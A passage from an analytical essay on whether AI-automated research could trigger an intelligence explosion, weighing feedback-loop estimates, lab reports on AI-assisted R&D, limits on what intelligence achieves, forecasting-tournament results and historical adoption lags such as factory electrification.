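### Why both percentages are shaky

The 15% depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The estimate that they improve threefold each year comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Other estimates range from 2.5-fold a year, also for pretraining, to 10-fold a year for all phases of training together. If research effort triples each year in every case, the threshold changes as follows.

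| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Gain in research output needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. But research effort may have grown more than threefold, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI said the share of its research computing power used for running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their calculation because no company publishes the share of its research budget spent on running AI.

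The 9% is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. Even if the fourfold figure is accurate, it covers only staff productivity, and research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose staff account for a third of research costs, roughly what one study found for training models. If cost shares reflect each input's importance, making staff four times as productive would raise total effort by a factor of only 1.6. That is about 3% per ECI point, which would give the loop only a fifth of the strength it needs.

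Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in September. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he writes that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came over the last eight points, the recent rate would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

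A possible reason is that, in their model, the uplift, u, depends on how much of the research budget is spent on running AI researchers. An older estimate implies that one extra ECI point is worth as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If running them took up half the budget, u would be between 0.08 and 0.15, at or below the threshold. If it took up the whole budget, u would be between 0.15 and 0.30, at or above the threshold. So the loop could cross the threshold just because companies hand more of the research to AI, even if new ideas stayed equally hard to find.

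### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies have published a lot about how they use AI, but very little of it measures the speed of research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. People therefore wrote less than a fifth of the code that month, but that doesn't show that Anthropic was working five times as fast.

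Suppose coding takes up a quarter of researchers' time. If AI does 80% of the coding instantly, it saves 20% of their total time, so research goes 1.25 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.33 times. The true gain would be smaller because people still have to check the code, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

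Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one class of errors, and the engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not shorten the development of the next model by four years.

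The fourfold figure comes from a March poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, who compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller. To make research as a whole four times as fast, AI would have to cut the total time by three quarters, which would require helping with much more than coding.

There is some evidence that AI speeds up its own improvement. In one project, Anthropic gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it, after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry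 over well to full-sized models.

Anthropic also tested its models' research judgment. Its staff found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and had several models suggest a different next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. These results are weaker evidence of good judgment than they may seem, because at 127 other moments, when the researchers had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

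In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI designed to run from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. It either led or did large parts under close direction in over 90% of the work. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any of the areas that Anthropic measured.

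Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, as it explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators could check whether the ratings are fair, but the index would still not measure how much faster research goes, because AI may lead a quarter of the tasks while people slow down the rest.

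OpenAI's figures have the same limits. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds a full workday to the total.

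The agents also need a lot of help. When they succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once in over half of cases. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025, but it had also acquired far more computing power. The company says research as a whole will probably speed up by less than these individual figures.

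### Does a doubling mean the loop has run away?

Since these reports came out, METR's investigation at Anthropic has provided the best evidence that AI really is speeding up research. METR's researchers confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, in a passage quoted by Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

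Anthropic has acknowledged that its progress could be twice as fast as in 2024–2025. Woodhouse argues in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that, if so, Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). It has not met the definition in *When AI builds itself*, because people still direct the work.

A doubling does not show self-sustaining acceleration either. A loop below the threshold also speeds up progress, because each improvement helps produce a smaller one. At a strength of 0.5, the contributions add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so algorithms eventually improve twice as fast as they would without the loop, as long as staff and chips keep growing at their old rates. To show that the acceleration sustains itself, METR would have to find that the pace keeps rising even when a company stops adding people and chips.

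METR's findings weaken Naam's argument that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, but his other arguments still hold. OpenAI's data suggested to him that AI could automate only short pieces of research, and he expected each further gain to need far more money and computing power than the last. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

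### The case for an explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the most detailed case on the other side in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argue that if AI could do all of AI R&D, better software alone might be enough to cause an explosion, even if the supply of chips stopped growing. They are replying to the many sceptics who expect hardware to hold back an explosion because chip factories take years to build.

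They argue that soon after AI can do the research, a company will be able to run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress will immediately become much faster. They say it will then keep accelerating if each improvement in software adds more research effort than the next improvement needs. When software becomes twice as efficient to run, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In the model above, u × c is then about 1 or more, and the outcome depends on whether r is above 1.

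Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1. From several studies, they estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This is faster than their estimate of the growth in research effort, which they measure by the number of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues assume slower progress in algorithms and also count the growing computing power for experiments as part of the effort, so they get an r of about 1, the borderline between an explosion and a slowdown. A modest change in either estimate would turn one into the other.

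If Eth and Davidson are right, AI could become far more capable within months on a fixed supply of chips. They acknowledge that training each new system takes time and that companies can run only a limited number of experiments at once. But they argue that better algorithms have also let training and experiments need less computing power, so both could speed up as AI keeps improving AI.

### Experiments and easy gains

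Limited computing power for experiments is the most serious obstacle to this scenario. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its R&D computing power on experiments and other work rather than on the final training of its models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a company's thousand AI researchers have a thousand promising ideas but the company can test only ten a week, more ideas won't help much.

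It is unclear how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses changes in the relative cost of staff and computing power to estimate how easily one replaces the other. In the later paper with Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and their co-authors call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. The cost per test may stay low if researchers can test ideas on small models, but each generation will need more expensive tests if ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones.

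An AI company could measure how much researchers and computing power each contribute to its progress by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving teams extra AI labour instead of extra people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

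AI may also run out of easy improvements. In July 2026, METR published an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people had already spent a long time optimising. METR interviewed human contributors and estimated that each 1% speedup had cost about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements for much less, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run, so it may not hold for other agents or other problems.

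Anthropic's own test looks far more favourable to AI. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made a small training program about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the result depends on how inefficient the program was at the start, and human contributors had already found many of the easy speedups in NanoGPT. The problems that limit leading AI models are probably more like NanoGPT than like Anthropic's program, since well-paid experts have worked on them for years.

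Even a real acceleration could be brief. If AI can improve only one of two equally expensive training processes, for example, it can cut total training costs by at most half. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which the loop is above the threshold for a while and then drops below it.

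They also point out that past gains in algorithms may have depended on growing computing power, because many of the new methods work best in very large training runs. If companies stopped adding chips, such methods would bring smaller and smaller gains. But researchers may have favoured methods for large models because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, they would have a strong reason to seek methods that work well on the chips they have.

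### Acceleration that stays inside the lab

An intelligence explosion might also have little effect on most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. For an explosion, only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research. AI could therefore keep improving at coding, mathematics and its own training while making little progress at running a business or planning a hospital.

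Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to become good at improving itself as suddenly as it became good at mathematics. Noahpinion quotes him as saying that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because it rewards persistence in finding easy improvements. One weakness of the comparison is that a computer can check a finished proof with little computation, while testing a promising idea about training may require a large experiment.

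In a post subtitled *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, Reed argues that nobody can become good at solving problems without problems to practise on. For most kinds of work, he thinks, those problems come from the real world, where gaining experience takes time. An AI could run a million coding exercises overnight in a data centre, but it could not learn overnight how a new sales strategy affects customers over a year. On this view, AI would have to work throughout the economy before it could become superhuman at everything, and companies would see its weaknesses along the way.

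Reed's argument is persuasive for skills that depend on slow feedback. It is weaker where practice in one field improves performance in another, as the rapid rise in scores on freelance projects suggests. The loop might also produce a way to learn from far less experience. Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible that an AI trying only to improve its benchmark scores could invent an algorithm that lets models keep learning while people use them. AI could then learn most jobs much as a new employee does, and a narrow acceleration would quickly broaden.

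### Fast progress below the threshold

The condition r × u × c > 1 determines whether progress keeps accelerating, not how fast it is. If AI took over all AI research, progress could become much faster even if the loop were too weak to keep it accelerating.

To see how, suppose that full automation multiplies research effort by ten overnight, that progress at first becomes ten times as fast, and that the supply of chips stays fixed. Let r be 1 and the strength of the loop stay at 0.56. If A is algorithmic efficiency, starting at 1, and the old rate was a tripling every year, then

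yearly growth rate of A = 10 × ln 3 × A^(0.56 − 1)

The exponent is negative, so growth slows as A rises. Even so, efficiency rises about 55-fold in the first year instead of threefold. That adds 26 points to the ECI, more than the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Efficiency rises fourfold in the second year and only about 2.3-fold in the third, slower than before automation.

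The tenfold jump is an assumption, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could make it much smaller. But full automation could also strengthen the loop, because AI would then do a larger share of the research. The jump could also come before full automation. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration while people were still doing part of the research.

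More capable AI could also speed up its own improvement by earning more revenue, which would pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this financial loop adds to the software loop, so the two together could pass the threshold even if neither did alone. They expect the financial loop to be slower. For now it also depends on investors, because the leading AI companies fund most of their spending with outside money rather than revenue.

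There has been no explosion in 2026, as we should expect if the loop is at about half strength and people still direct most of the research. This gives little reassurance about what will happen once people no longer direct most of it. In the example above, a company would make several years' progress in the first year, and during the first few weeks its researchers would struggle to tell whether the pace was about to rise or fall.

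## Limits on what more intelligence can achieve

Even if the loop did speed up and AI became far more intelligent than people within a year, premise 2 could still be false, because the extra intelligence might achieve very little. Several writers suspect this, but they disagree about what sets the limit. François Chollet thinks the limit lies in intelligence itself, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to the randomness of events, and Clifford Sosin points to a shortage of facts.

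### A best possible mind

In a series of posts in March 2026, which Smith quotes in Noahpinion, Chollet described intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how much skill a learner gets out of a given amount of experience. This ratio has a best possible value. He compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", since polishing a ball that is already nearly round makes little difference. Chollet concedes that smart people are not quite at the optimum and that machines have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

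Smith had raised a similar possibility a year earlier. He wrote that talking to Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal man if the subject were where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody can choose a place for lunch much better than that.

People are closer to the optimum in some games than in others. Any child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better. In chess, a machine beat the human champion in 1997, and machines now play far better than any person. Chollet could answer that chess programs win through speed, which he counts separately. His own ARC-AGI-3 games are a fairer test because they measure learning, and GPT-6 Astra learned nearly all of them faster than the median person. But that result doesn't show how much better a machine could learn than the best humans, because the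 comparison is with the median person.

Even if Chollet is right, a small improvement near the optimum can matter a great deal in long tasks. If an AI can't recover from mistakes, raising its success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the share of 250-step tasks it finishes from 8% to 78%. An optimum would be a bigger problem for Good's argument, in which every machine can design a better one, because the sequence would have to stop somewhere, possibly not far above human intelligence.

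### Error that no forecaster can remove

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI far outperforms people mainly where speed is decisive, as in chess, and that few real-world tasks are like that. They say many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and they think trained people already perform close to the limit this sets.

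A common way to score forecasts, the Brier score, makes the idea precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event's true chance is p and a forecaster gives it a chance of q, the average score is

p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

More intelligence can reduce a forecaster's own error, but not the uncertainty that remains even when the true chance of an event is known. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 60% gets an average Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better. A perfect forecaster averages 0.21, and no amount of intelligence can improve on that. However, the true chance depends on what anyone could know in advance, so an unpublished opinion poll could make an election more predictable than it looks to people who haven't seen the poll.

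Chaotic systems are the clearest case of such a limit. They follow fixed laws without any chance involved, yet a tiny error in measuring their present state grows until the forecast is worthless. Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless at 6.4 degrees. That takes six doublings, or 12 days. Instruments that are ten times as precise start with an error of 0.01 degrees, but the doublings soon use up the advantage:

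extra days of forecast = 2 × log₂(10) ≈ 6.6

A hundredfold improvement in measurement precision adds 13 days to the forecast, and a millionfold improvement adds 40. Real weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the measurements, but could not recover details the instruments missed.

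AI could improve many systems even if chaos makes their distant future impossible to predict. A broad forecast is sometimes enough. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular day next July, but anyone can forecast that July will be warmer than January, which is enough to decide when to plant tomatoes. Constant correction can also replace prediction, as when a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a forecast.

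### How AI has done in forecasting tournaments

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view testable by predicting that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

The best test comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments between AI systems, or bots, and its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track records. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots gave probabilities for 297 questions whose answers would all be known within months. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots, then combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros were better.

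| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

By the spring, the bots had almost caught up with the Pros, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the teams ran from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the newest figures. The difference between the teams that summer was far too small to rule out luck, and so was the bots' improvement since the spring. Pros still took the top four places in the summer's individual ranking, but in the spring nine of the ten Pros had beaten every bot.

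AI did better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. On 5 September bots finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One man in Texas built the winning bot, and he says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the Hindustan Times cautions that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the questions cover only about the next four months.

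A third comparison is harder to interpret. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute warned that it had last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to adjust statistically for the difference in questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its points about the design are fair.

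Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters can see a recent market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that always submitting that price would score about 71 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy the price. The superforecasters, who had also seen the price, scored 75.6, and the best AI system scored 76.6. None of the 527 entries demonstrably beat the price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

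By December 2026, AI had matched trained people on short-range forecasting questions but had not meaningfully surpassed them. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, though many of the questions were about business or technology rather than geopolitics. Their argument also requires that people be near the limit of what public information allows, which matching them doesn't show. If both Metaculus teams had been at that limit, they would have given nearly the same probabilities. But the spring confidence interval implies that their scores on a typical question differed by about 18 points in either direction. Each team evidently knew or noticed things that the other missed, so a forecaster who combined their strengths should beat both.

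In the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best people at about 70%. He is responding to Daniel Reeves, who helped show in 2010 that prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports and film revenues by only 3% to 6%. Alexander argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched. Pros on Metaculus beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for markets in the sports study. A constant 50% forecast scores 0.25, so the Pros must score about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that error is irreducible.

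In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass the Pros by mid-2027. If the bots remain level for another year or two while the underlying models keep improving, Narayanan and Kapoor will have a much stronger case.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

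The donations don't quite refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection to an earlier study, in which AI tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. But they based their prediction on the claim that skilled people are close to the limit, and AI's advantage of nearly three to one suggests that the canvassers were far from it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. Persuasion against self-interest may never be properly tested, since few ethics committees would approve an experiment that tried to talk people into seriously harming themselves.

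### Facts that reasoning can't supply

Sosin's argument, which Smith also quotes, would hold even in a world without randomness. He says that people have only a few scattered facts and use reasoning to fill the gaps between them. Mathematics, coding and most administrative work follow patterns regular enough for a better reasoner to fill those gaps very well. But most of what matters comes from complex systems, where the only way to learn more is through direct observation.

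Chaos, which Smith uses to explain this limit, fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim better. In a chaotic system, even many new measurements extend the forecast only slightly, whereas Sosin expects new facts to be what helps. For example, a large enough trial will reveal whether a new drug damages the liver of one patient in 5,000, which no amount of thought can do. Collecting facts is therefore another weak link, and is often slow. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that societies limit experiments on people, from drug tests to economic policy, and probably won't let AI developers scale them up quickly.

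A better reasoner can still get by with fewer experiments. Suppose a cable has a break in one of 1,000 sections. An engineer who tests the sections one by one needs about 500 tests on average, but one who tests whether the signal reaches the midpoint, then the midpoint of the faulty half, and so on, needs only ten. Nobody, however intelligent, can be sure of finding the break with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests. So Sosin is right that there is a minimum number of experiments, but how much AI can gain depends on how far above that minimum people are now, which surely differs from one science to another.

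Many existing facts also go unused because nobody has time to find them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that the company's agent read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. He writes that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He thinks AI's main advantage is this capacity for research, not better judgment.

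AI has been weaker at predicting the effects of a change, such as how a new policing policy would affect crime. The Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that a year later the institute's experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Transforming an economy requires answers to such questions, and past data often isn't enough to separate the effect of a policy from the circumstances that led to it.

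### Smith's reply

Smith thinks AI could transform the economy even if it never becomes much more intelligent than people. His most obvious reason is that companies can add copies of AI far faster than the human population grows, as Besiroglu also argued. Smith compares building more data centres to discovering how to manufacture land in any city.

Forecasting already shows what AI can add by running quickly and in many copies, even at a roughly human level of skill. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. People can therefore ask for forecasts on thousands of questions that would never have been worth the price before.

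But adding copies also has diminishing returns. One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into about $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he says he couldn't repeat this because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar bots were now competing for the rest. Adding more forecasters doesn't always improve the answer to a single question, either. Wilson found that in the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best bots alone.

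Smith also expects AI to capture know-how that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, rivals can't steal the method because it consists of countless small tricks spread among the employees, some of whom don't realise what they are doing right. He suggests that American companies trying to match China's refining of rare earths could give their workers smart glasses and gloves and fill the plants with sensors. AI would study the recordings and propose small changes, many of which would fail. It would have to process an enormous amount of data, but it wouldn't need superhuman insight.

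Narayanan and Kapoor reach nearly the opposite conclusion about unwritten knowledge. They expect that AI will have to learn it sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm, because firms may refuse to share their data. Smith's proposal also depends on physical trials, so Sosin's limit still applies. A refinery can test only so many changes in a week. Replying to a reader on Noahpinion, Smith concedes that all of this is speculative.

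Smith's most ambitious suggestion is that AI may exploit patterns too complex for any person to understand or explain, which he calls "cloud laws". Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws behind human communication and found few, yet language models now write fluently. He wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air also follow such patterns. The forecasting results offer little support for this so far. If politics followed patterns that only AI could detect, and present systems could detect them, the bots should have clearly outperformed the Pros. A system built and trained for one such field might do better than a general language model.

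### A slower version of premise 2

Premise 2 is only that AI near human level can transform research and the economy, so Smith's reply supports it as written. For AI research, copies alone may be enough, since Eth and Davidson's case for an explosion starts from a large number of AI researchers and doesn't require any of them to be a genius.

For the economy, Smith's route is slower than the one most people had in mind, because somebody has to pay for the data centres, build the robots, install the sensors and run the trials. He expects each person eventually to have far more machines working for them, as happened after industrialisation, but he doesn't expect output to explode to infinity.

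Smith also asks readers to imagine that every company could improve its production processes five times as fast as today. If all of the roughly 2% annual growth in American productivity came from such improvements, which is a generous assumption, growth would rise to about 10% a year. Output per hour would then double in about seven years instead of 35. That would be extraordinary by ordinary standards, but well below the 20% or 30% a year that economists call a singularity, and it could begin only after companies had installed the equipment. Smith doesn't say when this might happen. On his account, we should expect the economy to look much the same two years after AI reaches human level.

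## Slow adoption and deliberate restraint

Premise 3 holds that once AI can do a task, people put it to use within a year or two. That leaves little time for changes that need new equipment and trial runs. If the premise is false, AI could be near human level and powerful enough to transform the economy while most people still worked as before. The deployment lag is the time between AI being able to do a task and people widely using it for that task. Most of the lag is unintended, but some of it comes from people who could go faster and choose not to.

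### From invention to reorganisation

A new technology usually reaches the economy in four stages. Somebody invents a method, a company turns it into a product, customers adopt the product, and they then reorganise their work around it. In a law firm, for example, the invention is a language model that can read contracts. The product is a program that compares each contract with the firm's standard terms and keeps clients' files private. The firm adopts the program by buying licences and getting its lawyers to use it. It reorganises its work by putting fewer junior lawyers on each deal and deciding who is responsible for a missed clause. Benchmark scores can rise as soon as the method is invented, but most of the effect on GDP comes only once work is reorganised.

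The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to spread. They accept that AI methods may improve very fast, but expect firms to adapt slowly. Where mistakes are dangerous, somebody also has to test each use separately. One of their examples is the hospital software company Epic's program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed about two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A better model might make fewer mistakes, but each hospital would still have to test whether it did.

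Other delays come from rules. The science writer Ruxandra Teslo campaigns for reform of clinical trials, where a good deal of the delay comes from governance as well as biology. Better AI doesn't remove such delays by itself, but a legislature or an agency can, sometimes quickly. Nobody can quickly give a hospital's staff ten years' experience with a new tool.

### How long factories took to electrify

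In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have said much the same about electricity.

Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors still supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it passed 50% only in the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity surged in the same decade, some forty years after the first power stations. According to Devine (1983), the share passed 50% slightly earlier, by 1920, and was about 78% in 1929.

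The layout of factories explains much of the delay. According to History News Network, a single huge steam engine drove every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed, so builders stacked the floors around the engine. Many owners at first used electricity to turn the same shafts and belts. This arrangement, group drive, added equipment without changing the building or the way materials moved through it. The big gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines to suit the work and redesign the factory.

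David also shows that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has spread past the halfway mark. In a simple version with an invented saving, suppose that factories that switch need 30% fewer inputs for the same output. Let f be the share of production that has switched and d the amount by which f rises in a year. The switch then adds this much to yearly productivity growth:

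0.3 × d / (1 − 0.3 × f)

Between 1899 and 1904, the electrified share rose by about 1.2 percentage points a year, which would add 0.4 points to growth. If the share had followed an S-shaped curve through the 1899 and 1904 figures, it would have been rising by 4.3 points a year at the halfway mark and adding 1.5 points to growth. A factory that switches early gains as much as one that switches later, but too few switch in the early years for the gains to show in the statistics.

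But forty years exaggerates how long owners took to exploit a finished technology. Engineers had the main components of a universal supply system only around 1902. David reports that the real price of power fell by just 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. A factory owner who kept his steam engine in 1895 may have been right. The productivity surge came less than twenty years after 1902. For roughly the first twenty of the forty years, electricity was still too expensive or too hard to get, which resembles a capability gap more than a deployment lag.

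David used the comparison to argue that in 1990 it was too early to be disappointed with computers, and he warns against using it to predict when a technology will bring benefits. AI is easier to adopt in at least one way, since a firm can start using it without constructing a building.

### Gains that the accounts hide

Some gains might already exist but be missing from the statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that firms adopting a major technology have to retrain staff, redesign processes and develop new products. This work creates lasting value, but national accounts record little of it as investment.

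A firm with 100 employees might produce goods worth $10 million a year. If it takes ten of them off production to redesign its work around AI, output falls to $9 million. Statisticians see the same workforce producing 10% less, although the ten have built an asset worth perhaps $1 million. When the ten return to production, the firm uses the new processes to make $11.5 million worth of goods. Statisticians credit the whole increase to productivity, because the redesigned processes don't appear among the firm's inputs. So measured productivity growth is first too low and then too high, and a graph of the error looks roughly like a J. The error disappears in the long run, once spending on such assets settles down.

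Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) found that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures implied, after adjusting for the hidden assets that go with computer hardware and software, such as trained staff and good processes. They used share prices to value these assets. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets would cost to replace, the researchers attribute part of the difference to hidden assets. But some of it may be monopoly profit or investors' over-optimism, and these would be especially hard to tell apart from hidden assets in the case of AI.

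A J-curve could hide an AI boom in 2026 only if unrecorded investment were enormous. To hide 3 percentage points of growth a year for three years, that investment's share of output would have to rise by about 3 points every year. By the end of the third year, firms would be spending roughly one working hour in eleven on redesigning their work, and office workers would notice this even if it didn't appear in the statistics.

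Surveys suggest nothing on this scale. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) questioned 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow at most firms, which mainly paid for subscriptions. They also found a productivity paradox like Solow's, and think the likely reason is a delay before revenue arrives. But the typical firm had added little equipment per worker, unlike in earlier waves of technology. AI may need less investment than electricity did and spread sooner, or most firms may still be at the stage of group drive, with a chatbot attached to the old way of working. In either case, a J-curve could mask modest gains but is unlikely to mask a boom.

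### What firms say they do with AI

The US Census Bureau keeps the best running count of AI use, surveying a rotating sample of American businesses every two weeks. Until autumn 2025, it asked whether they used AI in producing goods or services. In November it began asking about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a bakery that uses AI only to write advertisements now counts. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group gives the figures for the old question, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives those for the new one.

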